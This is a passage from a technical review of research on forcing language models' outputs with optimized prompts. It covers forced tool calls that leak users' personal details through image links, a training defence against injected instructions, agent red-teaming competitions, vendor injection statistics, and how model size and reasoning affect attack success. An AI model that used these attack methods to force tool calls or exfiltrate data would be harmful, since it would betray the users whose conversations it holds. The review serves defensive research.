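Prompt injection typically targets an agent, a language model connected to tools such as an inbox, a browser or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and its arguments in a fixed format. Other software scans the model's output for this format and carries out any call it finds. An attacker who wants an agent to forward an invoice can look up the format, fill in their own address and use the result as the output to force.

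### Forcing a tool call

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a gradient-guided search to find prompts that force tool calls. One target output was a link to an image on the attacker's server, with personal details from the user's conversation in the address. A chat application that loads images automatically sends those details to the attacker.

They considered this harder than making a model begin its reply agreeably, as in a jailbreak, because a tool call has to follow the syntax exactly. The personal details also differ from one conversation to the next, so the prompt had to work as a general instruction rather than encode one fixed output, like the strings that Geiping and colleagues used to extract system prompts.

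The prompts produced a correct tool call at least 80% of the time on three open text models from 2024 with 9 to 70 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues also optimized a prompt on Mistral's open weights and tried it on LeChat, the company's public chatbot. LeChat made the tool call every time, and about 80% of the details it leaked were the kind the attack targeted.

According to Willison, Mistral has since restricted which images LeChat displays. This closed the leak without changing the model. An attacker may be able to force the link as easily as before, but no longer gains anything by doing so.

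### A separate role for untrusted text

In *Imprompter*'s main example, the victim finds the prompt online and pastes it into their own message, so the model has good reason to follow it. When the attacker's text arrives in a web page or an email, the developer can label it as untrusted and train the model not to follow instructions in it.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Meta-SecAlign*, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B (both 2024). The usual chat template has one role for the system prompt and another for the user, and they added a third, called "input", for outside data. The application has to put each piece of text in the right role and stop attackers from inserting the special markers that end the untrusted part.

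The model also has to learn what the new role means. Chen and colleagues took ordinary tasks that come with some data, such as writing a recipe for a named dish, and hid an unrelated instruction in the data. They call the whole input x. Let y₊ be the answer to the user's task and y₋ the answer to the hidden instruction. The training minimises

−log σ( β · [ (L(y₋) − L₀(y₋)) − (L(y₊) − L₀(y₊)) ] )

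L(y) is the token-forcing loss of the answer y after the input x, and L₀(y) is the same loss before this training. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Chen and colleagues write an equivalent formula with probabilities. The bracket grows when the loss on the attacker's answer rises relative to the loss on the user's. The training thus directly makes the attacker's answer less likely, at least after the handwritten injections in the training data, so this defence links forcing difficulty to injection risk by design.

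An earlier training recipe, *SecAlign* (2024), always put the hidden instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught the 70-billion-parameter model to ignore the last instruction in any message, even the user's own. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the model completed only 6% of its tasks without an attack. It also never made the attacker's tool call, but this is weak evidence of security because the model hardly did anything. *Meta-SecAlign* puts about half of the hidden instructions at the beginning of the data instead, and the resulting model completed 84.5% of the tasks.

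These are the success rates of several attacks before and after the new training:

| Attack | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Print "Hacked", handwritten injections | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Print "Hacked", GCG suffix | 98.1% | 47.1% |
| Harmful tool call, InjecAgent benchmark | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful tool call, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% |

The second row gives the before-and-after comparison that *Claudini* lacks, but only for one optimizer and one target word. On the 8-billion-parameter model, GCG's success rate fell from 87.0% to 20.7%. So the training that protected agents from handwritten injections also made this word harder to force with GCG. But the two effects differed greatly in size on the 70-billion-parameter model, where handwritten injections almost stopped working while GCG still succeeded nearly half the time.

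### From random targets to injections

*Claudini* tested its new optimizers on the same defence. For each of 50 instructions that the AI agents hadn't used during development, the researchers put the instruction in the user role and an injection with 20 tokens chosen by the optimizer in the input role. An attack succeeded if the model printed "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked.

The agents had developed these optimizers on random targets and other models, but the best two each forced the word for all 50 instructions on Meta-SecAlign-70B. The best older optimizer, after tuning, forced it for 41 (82%). A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best rate was 92%.

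Apart from the optimizer that copied its target into the suffix, the optimizers also ranked in the same order in both tests. Kimi K2.6's and Claude's optimizers had random-target losses of about 0.25 on Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) and succeeded on every instruction. GPT-5.5's optimizer had a loss of 2.10 and succeeded on 92% of the instructions. The best tuned older method had a loss of 2.45, and no older method succeeded on more than 82% of the instructions.

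This is good evidence that an optimizer's ability to force random strings carries over to prompt injections. A security team could develop optimizers on random targets, which are easy to generate and need no judge, and then use them to test a defence.

The results also make the defence look weaker. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best new optimizer forced the word from the trained model 92% of the time, while GCG had forced it from the untrained model 87% of the time. The two tests used different numbers of instructions, but the new optimizer didn't have a larger budget. Chen and colleagues allowed GCG up to 256,000 candidates per instruction, and *Claudini*'s budget allows fewer than that if the whole prompt has more than about 30 tokens. The training may still have increased the computation the attack needs, because the new optimizers might need far less on the original Llama models.

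The results in *Claudini* don't show that a model's random-target score predicts its injection risk, because *Claudini* compares optimizers on two sizes of one defended model and reports no random-target loss for either.

The standard random-target test might miss this defence completely, because it includes no trusted instruction that competes with the suffix. The training is meant to keep the model obedient to its user, and *SecAlign* acknowledges that its method doesn't stop jailbreaks or data extraction. Llama-3.3-70B and Meta-SecAlign-70B could therefore have almost the same random-target loss, even though handwritten injections make Llama-3.3-70B print "Hacked" 95.7% of the time and Meta-SecAlign-70B only 0.5%.

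Researchers could check this by running the random-target test twice on both models, first with the suffix in the user role, then with it in the input role alongside an ordinary user request. If the training raises the loss only in the second test, a single forcing score per model isn't enough, and injection risk would have to be measured with the suffix in the input role, where attackers' text arrives.

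### One word and a harmful action

"Hacked" is also a very easy target because the injected text in Chen and colleagues' tests asks for the word by name. The tokens found by search only have to get the model to follow that instruction, whereas a suffix for a random target has to specify the whole string.

With handwritten injections, whether a model prints this one word is a poor guide to whether it takes harmful actions. Without defensive training, Qwen3-4B (2025) and Qwen3.6-27B (2026) both printed the word for every instruction, but on AgentDojo the smaller model made the attacker's tool call in 3.4% of the tests and the larger one in 26.7%.

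The comparison is a little unfair to the one-word test, because there Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of injection per instruction and counted a success if any of them worked, so both models could easily reach the maximum. On AgentDojo they used only one kind, and the application repeated the user's request after the untrusted text as an extra defence. A weak agent may also try to obey the attacker and fail.

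Some attacks need several tool calls in a row, for example to find a file, open it and send it. Between calls, the tools return text that the attacker may not know in advance. The attacker then has no single sequence of tokens to force, and the injected text has to keep working as the context changes.

### Attacks by people

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved assistants with tools, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

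Participants could read the conversation up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, such as a tool call with particular arguments. In nearly all scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried it out. This setup is close to token forcing, except that it has no optimizer.

In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user, so the agent's final reply couldn't mention it. The success rate is then a product:

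P(action) · P(hidden | action)

Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its reply then passed the second check about 53% of the time, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) was the most resistant, at 0.5%. It rarely took the harmful action, and when it did, its reply passed the second check only 24% of the time. A forcing loss for the tool call could at best predict how often a model takes the harmful action. The second check has no exact target, because many different replies can hide an attack. Dziemian and colleagues also found no consistent pattern across model families in how often replies passed it.

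An attacker who keeps trying can still succeed in many scenarios even when the success rate per attempt is low. Attacks succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But real attackers can seldom read the conversation beforehand, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates they measured as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

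Meta-SecAlign-70B was among the 13 models. For a benchmark, the organisers kept up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, including 217 against Meta-SecAlign. People must therefore have attacked it successfully in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that don't need images. By comparison, the fixed AgentDojo attack succeeded in 1.9% of tests. Dziemian and colleagues also cite Nasr and others (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

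The competition can't show whether forcing scores predict how often human attackers succeed, because only four of the models had public weights. With four models, even perfect agreement between two rankings has a p-value of 0.08. Attack success rates were only weakly correlated with general ability, as measured by a test of difficult science questions (−0.31, not statistically significant). Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and its training matter more than general ability.

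### Closed models

Outsiders can't run a gradient-guided search on closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. Many searches without gradients still need the probability the model assigns to the target output, to tell which failed attempts came closest. The attacker in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) sees only which tool the agent picks, so if the agent never picks the attacker's tool, the attacker can't compare the failed attempts. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite the attack text and tested the rewrites on a substitute agent.

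Attackers have some ways around the lack of gradients. Dziemian and colleagues cite Labunets and others (2025), who used a fine-tuning interface to optimize injections against proprietary models. An attacker can also optimize on an open model and hope the result transfers. This worked on LeChat, where Mistral had published the weights of a very similar model.

Attacks are less certain to transfer to an unrelated closed model. When the competition organisers reran successful attacks, none that had worked on Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. People wrote these attacks in ordinary text, so optimized suffixes may behave differently. But the ease of attacking an open model seems to be weak evidence of how easy the strongest closed models are to attack.

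Most of the published figures for closed models come from system cards, the safety reports that companies release with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat compiled figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. As success rates for the attacker, these are:

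| Model (2026) | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | 0.5% |

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

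The table can't show which company's models are safer, because each company chose its own attacks and settings. OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. It sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI also used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6 and continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's figures therefore mostly measure how well its models resist the kind of attacker they trained against. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, TechRepublic adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

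The setting and the number of attempts can matter as much as the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

In about a fifth of the cases, every one of the 200 attempts failed. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success. Some scenarios or attacks must therefore have been much easier than others, so a forcing loss from one setting would probably be a poor guide to the others.

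The companies could test the link themselves, since they have the weights. They could run the same optimizers on each model they have released, searching for tokens in a tool's reply that force a fixed tool call. OpenAI could then see whether the drop from 3.77% to 0.21% came with a higher forcing loss. If the loss hardly changed, GPT-6 Astra may have learned to resist the injections that GPT-Red writes while remaining about as easy to force with an optimized suffix.

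## Does forcing get harder as models grow?

Nearly all published forcing results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models behind commercial agents are probably much larger, so the results may not carry over to them. A larger model could be easier to force because each input vector has more dimensions for an attacker to adjust, or because the model is better at following a request to repeat a string. It could also look harder to force only because each step of the search takes more compute.

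### The price of a step

The computation that a search needs is roughly

C = 2 · N · T · A

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens the model reads in each attempt, and A is the number of attempts. With a fixed budget, a 2-billion-parameter model gets about three and a half times as many attempts as a 7-billion-parameter model and four times as many as an 8-billion-parameter one.

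*Claudini* uses a fixed compute budget, so larger models get fewer optimization steps and look harder to force. This may partly explain why Gemma-2-2B looked easier to force than Gemma-7B (both 2024) with every older optimizer. The two models are also from different generations of Gemma, so their training differs. Rerunning Gemma-7B with three to four times the compute would show how much of the gap comes from the fixed budget.

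Bhargava and colleagues (2023) kept the number of steps and candidates fixed instead. A GCG search took about two minutes on one A100 GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model, and four to eight minutes on four A100s for Falcon-40B. Falcon-40B is less than six times as large but took 8 to 16 times as much GPU time, probably because splitting a model across GPUs wastes some time.

The compute needed to search for a working string is a real obstacle for an attacker, unless they can copy one from someone else.

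### How much one input vector controls

Soft prompts are the easiest way to measure how much control an input of a given length provides. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each experiment used random tokens as the starting text and a string of random tokens as the target. The optimizer could add any numbers to the input vectors of the first a tokens, and usually had 300 gradient steps to make greedy decoding produce the target. For each a, Fort estimated the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%. It grew in proportion to a:

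t_max = κ · a

κ is the number of output tokens that one input vector controls. To test weaker attacks, Fort made a single change to the vectors force up to eight targets after eight different starting texts, or let the optimizer change only some of the numbers in each vector. On Pythia-1.4B (2023), twelve combinations of these settings fell on the same line. What mattered was how many numbers the optimizer could set for each output token, however they were distributed.

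Fort also expressed the results in bits. An input vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. It controls about 128 tokens, which contain about 2,000 bits, so the attacker has to set about 16 input bits for every output bit.

| Model (2023) | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per vector | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
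| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |

Pythia-1.4B is 20 times as large as Pythia-70M, and each of its vectors controls about five times as many tokens. Most of this increase comes from its vectors being four times as wide. The ratio in bits has no clear trend with model size.

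Fort calls the ratio remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. That range fits the Pythia models but not Phi-1, whose ratio is 49. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and the same width, yet a vector controls nearly twice as many tokens in Phi-1.5. Training differences can therefore matter as much as a large difference in size.

Pythia-2.8B is an exception to the trend within its family, since its vectors control fewer tokens than those of Pythia-1.4B. This reversal is more likely to come from the model than from this particular search, which ran for 300 steps on every model and might have been too short for the largest one. Kuratov and colleagues found the same reversal using passages from books as targets and a different criterion for success. In their tests, one vector could store 128 tokens for Pythia-2.8B and 160 for Pythia-1.4B.

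The altered vectors can control output tokens that come much later. On Pythia-70M, inserting up to 100 random tokens between the vectors and the target made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens, a third as many as with no gap.

### Vectors against text

Fort also searched for real tokens, but only on Pythia-70M. Fort went through the first positions of a 40-token text in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each one and kept the best. Forcing one output token half of the time took about 12 input tokens, forcing two took 17 and forcing four took 33. Overall, Fort estimates that it takes eight input tokens to control one output token, whereas a single input vector controls 24 output tokens. A vector is therefore about 200 times as powerful as a token on this model.

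The token attack is more efficient when measured in bits, needing about 8 input bits for each output bit, compared with about 22 for the vector attack. Fort considers this gap small for such different attacks and takes that as support for a geometric theory in which an attack's strength depends on how many input dimensions the attacker controls relative to the output. The comparison assumes that the model uses all 16 bits of every number, which Fort doubts. If it used only about six, the two ratios would be equal.

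The eight-token figure also depends on the search, which never revises an earlier choice. *Claudini* gave its optimizers 1.5 input tokens per output token, and the best ones still reached a low loss on Qwen-2.5-7B (2024).

Still, Fort's first token result is similar to one from a model 100 times as large. On Falcon-7B (2023), Bhargava and colleagues forced 46% of randomly chosen single tokens with ten prompt tokens or fewer. On Pythia-70M, Fort needed about 12 for a 50% success rate. The searches and starting texts differed, so this is only weak evidence that model size matters little when the input must be text. That would make sense, because wider vectors don't give a text attacker more prompts to choose from, and the counting bound depends only on the vocabulary and the lengths of the prompt and output.

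Wider vectors matter more when outsiders can influence the vectors directly. As examples, Fort mentions models that take images and retrieval systems that insert documents as vectors instead of text.

### Packing long texts into one vector

The experiments by Kuratov and colleagues extend the comparison to 8 billion parameters. Their criterion was 99% accuracy given the true preceding tokens. These are the results for books:

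| Model | Numbers per vector | Longest text, in tokens | Bits supplied by the vector | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (2023) | 768 | 80 | 396 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M (2023) | 1,024 | 96 | 431 | 0.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B (2023) | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (2024) | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (2024) | 3,072 | 1,024 | 3,292 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 1.2 |

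The lengths are approximate because the team tried only certain values. After 1,568 tokens, for example, the next length was 2,048.

Within each family in the table, capacity grows with size, mostly because the vectors get wider. Pythia-2.8B, which is not in the table, is an exception. Its vectors are wider than Pythia-1.4B's but store less. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B, but its vectors are only twice as wide and supply 2.3 times as many bits. For random words, where the model can't predict much by itself, the longest text grew from 316 to 792 tokens.

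The differences between model families are larger. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have equally wide vectors, but Llama's can store a text about three times as long. Kuratov and colleagues warn against directly comparing the bits stored by models with different vocabularies, though vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B could store 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

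A stricter test gives the same trend within families but a different order between them. Meyer and colleagues required the model to generate the whole text from its own output. They published the ratio of predicted to measured capacity for each model, together with the numbers behind the prediction, so it is possible to work backwards to the measured values:

- Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B: about 90, 110 and 290 tokens per vector
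- Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B (2024): about 70 and 80
- Llama-3.2-1B: about 140

In the two model families with several entries, capacity grows with model size, though only slightly for Qwen. But Llama-3.2-1B stores half as much per vector as Pythia-1B, so the claim that larger models are easier to steer with vectors holds up best within one family.

### Forcing small and large models with text

Larger models could also be easier to force because they are better at obeying requests. When Cherepanova and Zou asked models to repeat a sentence, the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-chat and Vicuna (both 2023) had lower losses than the 7-billion-parameter versions. With optimized prompts, however, LLaMA-2-13B-chat reproduced fewer Wikipedia sentences exactly than the 7-billion-parameter version did.

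Better obedience can also work against the attacker, because a model that follows instructions well is less likely to produce an output the developer has forbidden. This may explain two results from Geiping and colleagues, whose system prompt prohibited refunds but not digits. Their numbers test succeeded every time on LLaMA-2-70B-chat (2023), as it had on the 7-billion-parameter version, and they concluded that scale does not solve the problem. But when the target was the car dealer's refund promise, the success rate was 100% on the smaller model and only 41% on the larger one.

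The refund target is also longer in plain words, and a string that forces it may have been harder to find for the larger model. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of search steps with the problem and don't report how many steps each model got. The 41% is an average overlap with the target, so many replies may have contained only part of the promise. In their obscenity test, several short strings worked every time on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, while the one they list for the 13-billion-parameter version worked 43% of the time. These are results for individual strings, so a second search could easily give different numbers.

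In prompt injection tests, larger models aren't consistently harder to force either. GCG made the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign (2025) output "Hacked" more often than the 8-billion-parameter version.

The two Falcon models provide a larger sample, because Bhargava and colleagues tested hundreds of targets with the same search settings:

| Target | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.2% of 5,000 | 97.0% of 500 |
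| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% of 1,875 | 85.7% of 750 |

The first row shows no effect of size. The second shows a small effect, but it is weak evidence. The 750 targets for Falcon-40B came from only ten starting texts, and each model had its own list of likely tokens. If the larger model puts more probability on its top few tokens, its 75th most likely token has a lower probability than the smaller model's and may be harder to force. Llama-7B (2023) reached 85.5% in the same test, so it differs from Falcon-7B, a model of the same size, about as much as the two Falcons differ from each other.

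Larger models don't seem to be much harder to force with text given the same number of attempts, at least when the target is neutral. They should look harder to force given the same amount of computation, because it allows fewer attempts on a larger model.

### Size and real attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. They used GCG to find ten tokens that would make the model choose the wrong label. This resembles token forcing with only two possible outputs.

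Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. When the models had to decide whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the models had to judge whether one word was longer than another. Results were also mixed for Qwen2.5 models (2024) with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

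The trend was much clearer for refusals. Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful questions that the models had refused at first, and the larger models were steadily more robust. They attribute this to safety training. When they trained classifiers on attacks, the larger classifiers needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust.

Differences in how much computation each attack step takes probably don't explain the Pythia results. Howe and colleagues also measured the attacker's computation as a share of the computation used in pretraining. All Pythia models were pretrained on about the same amount of text, so an equal share allows roughly the same number of attempts on each model. By this measure, additional computation often helped the attacker slightly less against larger models.

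Attackers still had the advantage overall. On spam classification, when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attack succeeded more often at every model size. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually come out ahead, though this is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

Other evidence on size is mixed. Howe and colleagues cite a 2022 study of three model sizes in which larger models were generally harder for people to attack, but they also note that attacks that fill a long context with examples often work better on larger models. Fort cites a claim by Wang and others (2023) that larger models are easier to jailbreak because they follow instructions better. For prompt injection, general ability correlated only weakly with attack success in Gray Swan's competition, and Qwen3.6-27B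 (2026) made the attacker's tool call far more often than Qwen3-4B (2025).

A successful attack can also do more damage on a larger model. Geiping and colleagues used an optimized string to make LLaMA-2-7B agree to a dangerous request, but they say its answer may have been a cake recipe. They found the 70-billion-parameter version more competent at such requests. Measuring only whether both models can be forced to give the same agreeable opening would miss this difference.

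These trends make it harder to test whether forcing difficulty predicts jailbreak risk. Suppose a researcher gives every model 10¹⁷ operations and compares chat models of different sizes. The larger ones will tend to look harder to force, because they get fewer attempts, and they may also be harder to jailbreak, because they learn more from safety training. The two scores would then correlate even if neither influenced the other. Comparing models of the same size or giving every model the same number of attempts avoids this.

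The Qwen2.5 chat models would be a good place to start, since Howe and colleagues have already measured how refusals change with size in these models. A researcher could force the same random tokens from each of the five sizes up to 14 billion parameters, first with the same amount of computation for every model and then with the same number of attempts. If the larger models were harder to force only when computation was equal, the likely reason would be that each attempt takes more computation on a larger model.

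### More time to reason

Developers can also use more computation on each reply by letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the amount of this computation for OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini (both 2024). Some of their tasks had an attacker try to force a particular answer. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, even though the researchers had not trained them against attacks on these tasks. In many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero, although there were important exceptions.

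Reasoning changes what an optimizer has to do. If r is the reasoning that the model writes after the input x, the probability of the target t is

P(t | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(t | x, r)

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. The optimizer can try to force one particular r together with the answer, which makes the target much longer. Or it can look for an input that leads to the answer after most kinds of reasoning. Nobody can list them all, so the search has to sample some.

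Both options increase the compute needed for each attempt. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the model processes 1,025 tokens per attempt instead of 25. On a 7-billion-parameter model, 10¹⁷ operations are then enough for about 7,000 attempts instead of nearly 300,000. Part of the benefit of reasoning against optimized attacks could therefore come from the extra compute per attempt, as with model size. Ordinary replies also take longer and use more of the defender's compute.

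Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also made smaller open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 (both 2025), more robust. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

One likely cause is that a longer text has more places where something can go wrong. If every 100 tokens of reasoning had a 1% chance of revealing a secret, 1,000 tokens would reveal it about 10% of the time and 5,000 tokens about 39% of the time. A forcing score for the final answer would not count these leaks, and might improve as leaks became more common.

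Reasoning also doesn't help every model equally. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that model size doesn't explain this. The paper proposes that reasoning works better when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so training on attacked data should make later reasoning more effective. Two models with the same forcing loss when they answer immediately could therefore differ considerably when both reason first.
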